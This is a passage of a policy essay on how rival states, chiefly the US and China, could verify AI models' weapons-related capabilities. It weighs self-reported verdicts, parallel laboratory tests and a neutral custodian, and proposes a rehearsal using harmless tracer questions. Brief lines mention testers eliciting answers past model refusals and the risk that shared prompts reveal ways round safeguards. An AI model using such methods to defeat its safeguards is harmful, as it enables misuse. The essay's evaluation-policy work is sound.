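Lewis sets three conditions for an agreement. The parties must share a sense of danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must agree that the danger needs joint action. There must also be few parties, because each additional one makes agreement harder. He would keep the talks out of the United Nations and would not let companies or campaigners sit as equals with governments, since that "risks turning negotiations into seminars".

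On his account, the second condition was missing in August 2026. China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and China appeared to believe it could manage them without pausing development. The dialogue that began the following month is only weak evidence against his view, because the two leaders neither defined nor wrote down what they agreed in Shenzhen.

Lewis also suspects that China would negotiate to slow the United States down. In talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A custodian would face the same problem when the states chose a pass mark. If American models were stronger in biology and Chinese models in chemistry, each government would want a strict mark in the subject where the other led. The states could reduce this temptation by setting the mark for each subject before anyone ran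 the items on a current model from either country, though both would still have a fair idea of the results.

His remaining arguments concern biology. Because the same equipment can make beer or a biological weapon, negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries. He recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and nearby soil samples seemed to show weapons work. He thinks so few people have used biological weapons mainly because they are unpredictable and can infect the attacker, and that AI will not change this.

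These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could verify a ban on making biological weapons with AI. They apply less well to a custodian, which would report how a model answered a set of questions and would never have to decide whether a building was a brewery. The Sudanese case supports having a custodian, since a government acted on a soil sample that no independent laboratory had analysed beforehand. Lewis's strongest point against a custodian is that it cannot exist unless both leaders want it.

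It is less clear whether they share his first condition, a common fear. *Trump-Xi Summit*, by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported for the first time documented misuse that could support the development of a biological weapon. Terrorists with such help from AI would threaten both countries. But Paxton worries more about how the two governments see each other. China might conclude from America's drive for AI superiority that its intentions about biological weapons had changed, whatever Washington said.

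A test measures what a model can teach its user, so it can't show what a government plans to do. A state that let a neutral body test its best model might look less threatening to its rival, but a state with a secret weapons programme could also allow such a test.

### What each alternative would prove

If Lewis is right about the politics, states will have to manage without a custodian. How much would they lose? Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B's new model is dangerous. A good test passes 95% of safe models and, by mistake, 10% of dangerous ones. If the model passes and A trusts the tester, then

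P(dangerous | pass) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

Suppose B runs the same test itself, and A thinks there is an even chance that B would announce a pass whatever happened. A would then expect B to announce a pass for 55% of dangerous models and 97.5% of safe ones. After a pass, A's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 30% to 19%. If A is certain that B would always announce a pass, the estimate stays at 30%. Most of the value of a test between rivals therefore comes from the tester's honesty.

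| Arrangement | What it shows a suspicious rival | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Each state tests its own models and shares a verdict | That a government is willing to vouch for its model | One answer, which may be false |
| Each tests the other's open-weight models | What those models can do, on the tester's own evidence | Nothing to the developer unless the tester publishes |
| Two national laboratories run an agreed test in parallel | Whether both can run a test properly | The agreed items, to both governments |
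| Companies test each other's models | How a model behaves on a competitor's questions | The questions, to the company under test |
| States share methods and no items | That the other side knows how to test | Testing skills, including some ways round safeguards |
| A custodian | What a closed model can do, if both trust the staff | A score to both states, items and transcripts to the staff |

**Sharing only a verdict** takes few resources, and both governments could begin at once. B could make its verdicts more credible by giving A hashes of the weights and the transcripts on the day of the test. If B's company later published the weights, A could confirm that it had the same model and test it. If one in four of B's models eventually became public, a government that had lied about three of them would have about a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of exposure. But B would know which models it meant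 to keep secret, and would limit any lies to those.

**Testing each other's open-weight models** needs no agreement, and OpenAI has already done it with Chinese models. China presents its low-cost open-source models as a public good, according to TNW, while the leading American models are closed. The United States can therefore learn a good deal about Chinese AI this way, but China can learn much less about the American models that worry it most. This would give China a stronger reason than the United States to want more than this kind of testing, unless China's own best models also became closed.

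**Parallel tests by two national laboratories** would suit the same open-weight models. An American and a Chinese laboratory would agree on the items, run them separately and exchange hashes of their scores before revealing the scores themselves. Since the model and the items are identical, a large difference in scores must come from elicitation, marking or an error in the set-up, and the laboratories could find the cause. Livermore and China's Research Institute of Chemical Defence would find the arrangement familiar, because both evaluate proficiency tests for the OPCW.

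It would not work for closed models. Each laboratory would have to test its own country's model on questions that its government had already read. Close agreement between the laboratories would show that both were competent, but A would still have to rely on B's own account of B's secret model.

**Tests between companies** have a small precedent. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own tests on each other's released models and published the results. They looked mainly at misbehaviour such as deception and flattery, and less at weapons knowledge. Companies have the best testers and can move quickly. But each company gains when a competitor looks unsafe, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. An American company would probably need an export licence to send weapons questions to a Chinese one, and a Chinese company would face suspicion at home if it opened its unreleased model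 to an American competitor.

**Sharing methods**, the alternative that Bessent described, produces no evidence about any particular model, but it could prevent a bad misunderstanding. For example, A's testers might report a low score because they didn't know how to get past refusals, and A's government might take the result as reassurance. States would have to leave out the most effective prompts, because these work as instructions for defeating safeguards on models already in use.

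Two states could combine several of these options. With shared methods and parallel tests of open-weight models, they would know fairly well what public models can do and how far to trust each other's testers. But neither would have independent evidence about the other's closed models. That gap is the argument for a custodian, and it is larger the further the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones.

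### A rehearsal with harmless questions

Nobody needs to settle the politics of a custodian before trying one. A and B could give a small neutral team questions that are secret but harmless, and see whether it keeps them secret and marks them fairly. The following design is a suggestion, with invented numbers:

1. A and B choose a host, perhaps in Switzerland, and about ten staff from third countries. They write down beforehand which results would count as failure.

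2. Each state writes 100 questions about harmless laboratory work, such as keeping yeast alive or testing drinking water. It seals them with hashes before sending them. Forty of each state's questions are tracers, multiple-choice questions about invented facts, for example the best temperature for a strain of yeast that does not exist.

3. Each state also supplies four copies of an open-weight model from its own country. It has secretly taught two of the four an invented procedure, and it seals a record of which two.

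4. The staff test all eight copies on machines with no outside connection. They mark the answers, and they say which two copies from each state know the procedure.

5. A and B open the sealed records. A team that was only guessing would name the right copies from both states once in 36 tries.

6. One state then appeals against a result, whether or not it has a real complaint, so that everyone can see how the appeal works.

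7. A year later, each state puts its own tracers to the other's new open-weight models. With four options per question, a model that has never met the invented facts should get about ten of the 40 right. It would get 18 or more by luck only about 0.5% of the time, so a score that high would suggest a leak.

The rehearsal would need no treaty, and because its questions would be harmless, it should raise few problems with export law. It could fit within the existing US–China dialogue, which Bessent expected to cover testing methods. The two governments could also report a suspected leak through their new incident channel and learn whether it works for anything smaller than an emergency.

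A failed trial with harmless questions would be more informative than a successful one. If a team lost track of questions about yeast, or the two states could not agree on its staff, nobody should trust it with questions about nerve agents. If the trial went well, the states would know that the routines worked and that both governments had followed them when little was at stake. They would learn much less about whether the team could keep out spies or whether its markers would refuse bribes, because no government would have reason to steal questions about yeast or bribe anyone over them.

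In the next round, each state could contribute real weapons-related items that it had already retired, after its experts had checked that a leak would do no serious harm. The stakes would be slightly higher because a rival's intelligence service would have some interest in these items.
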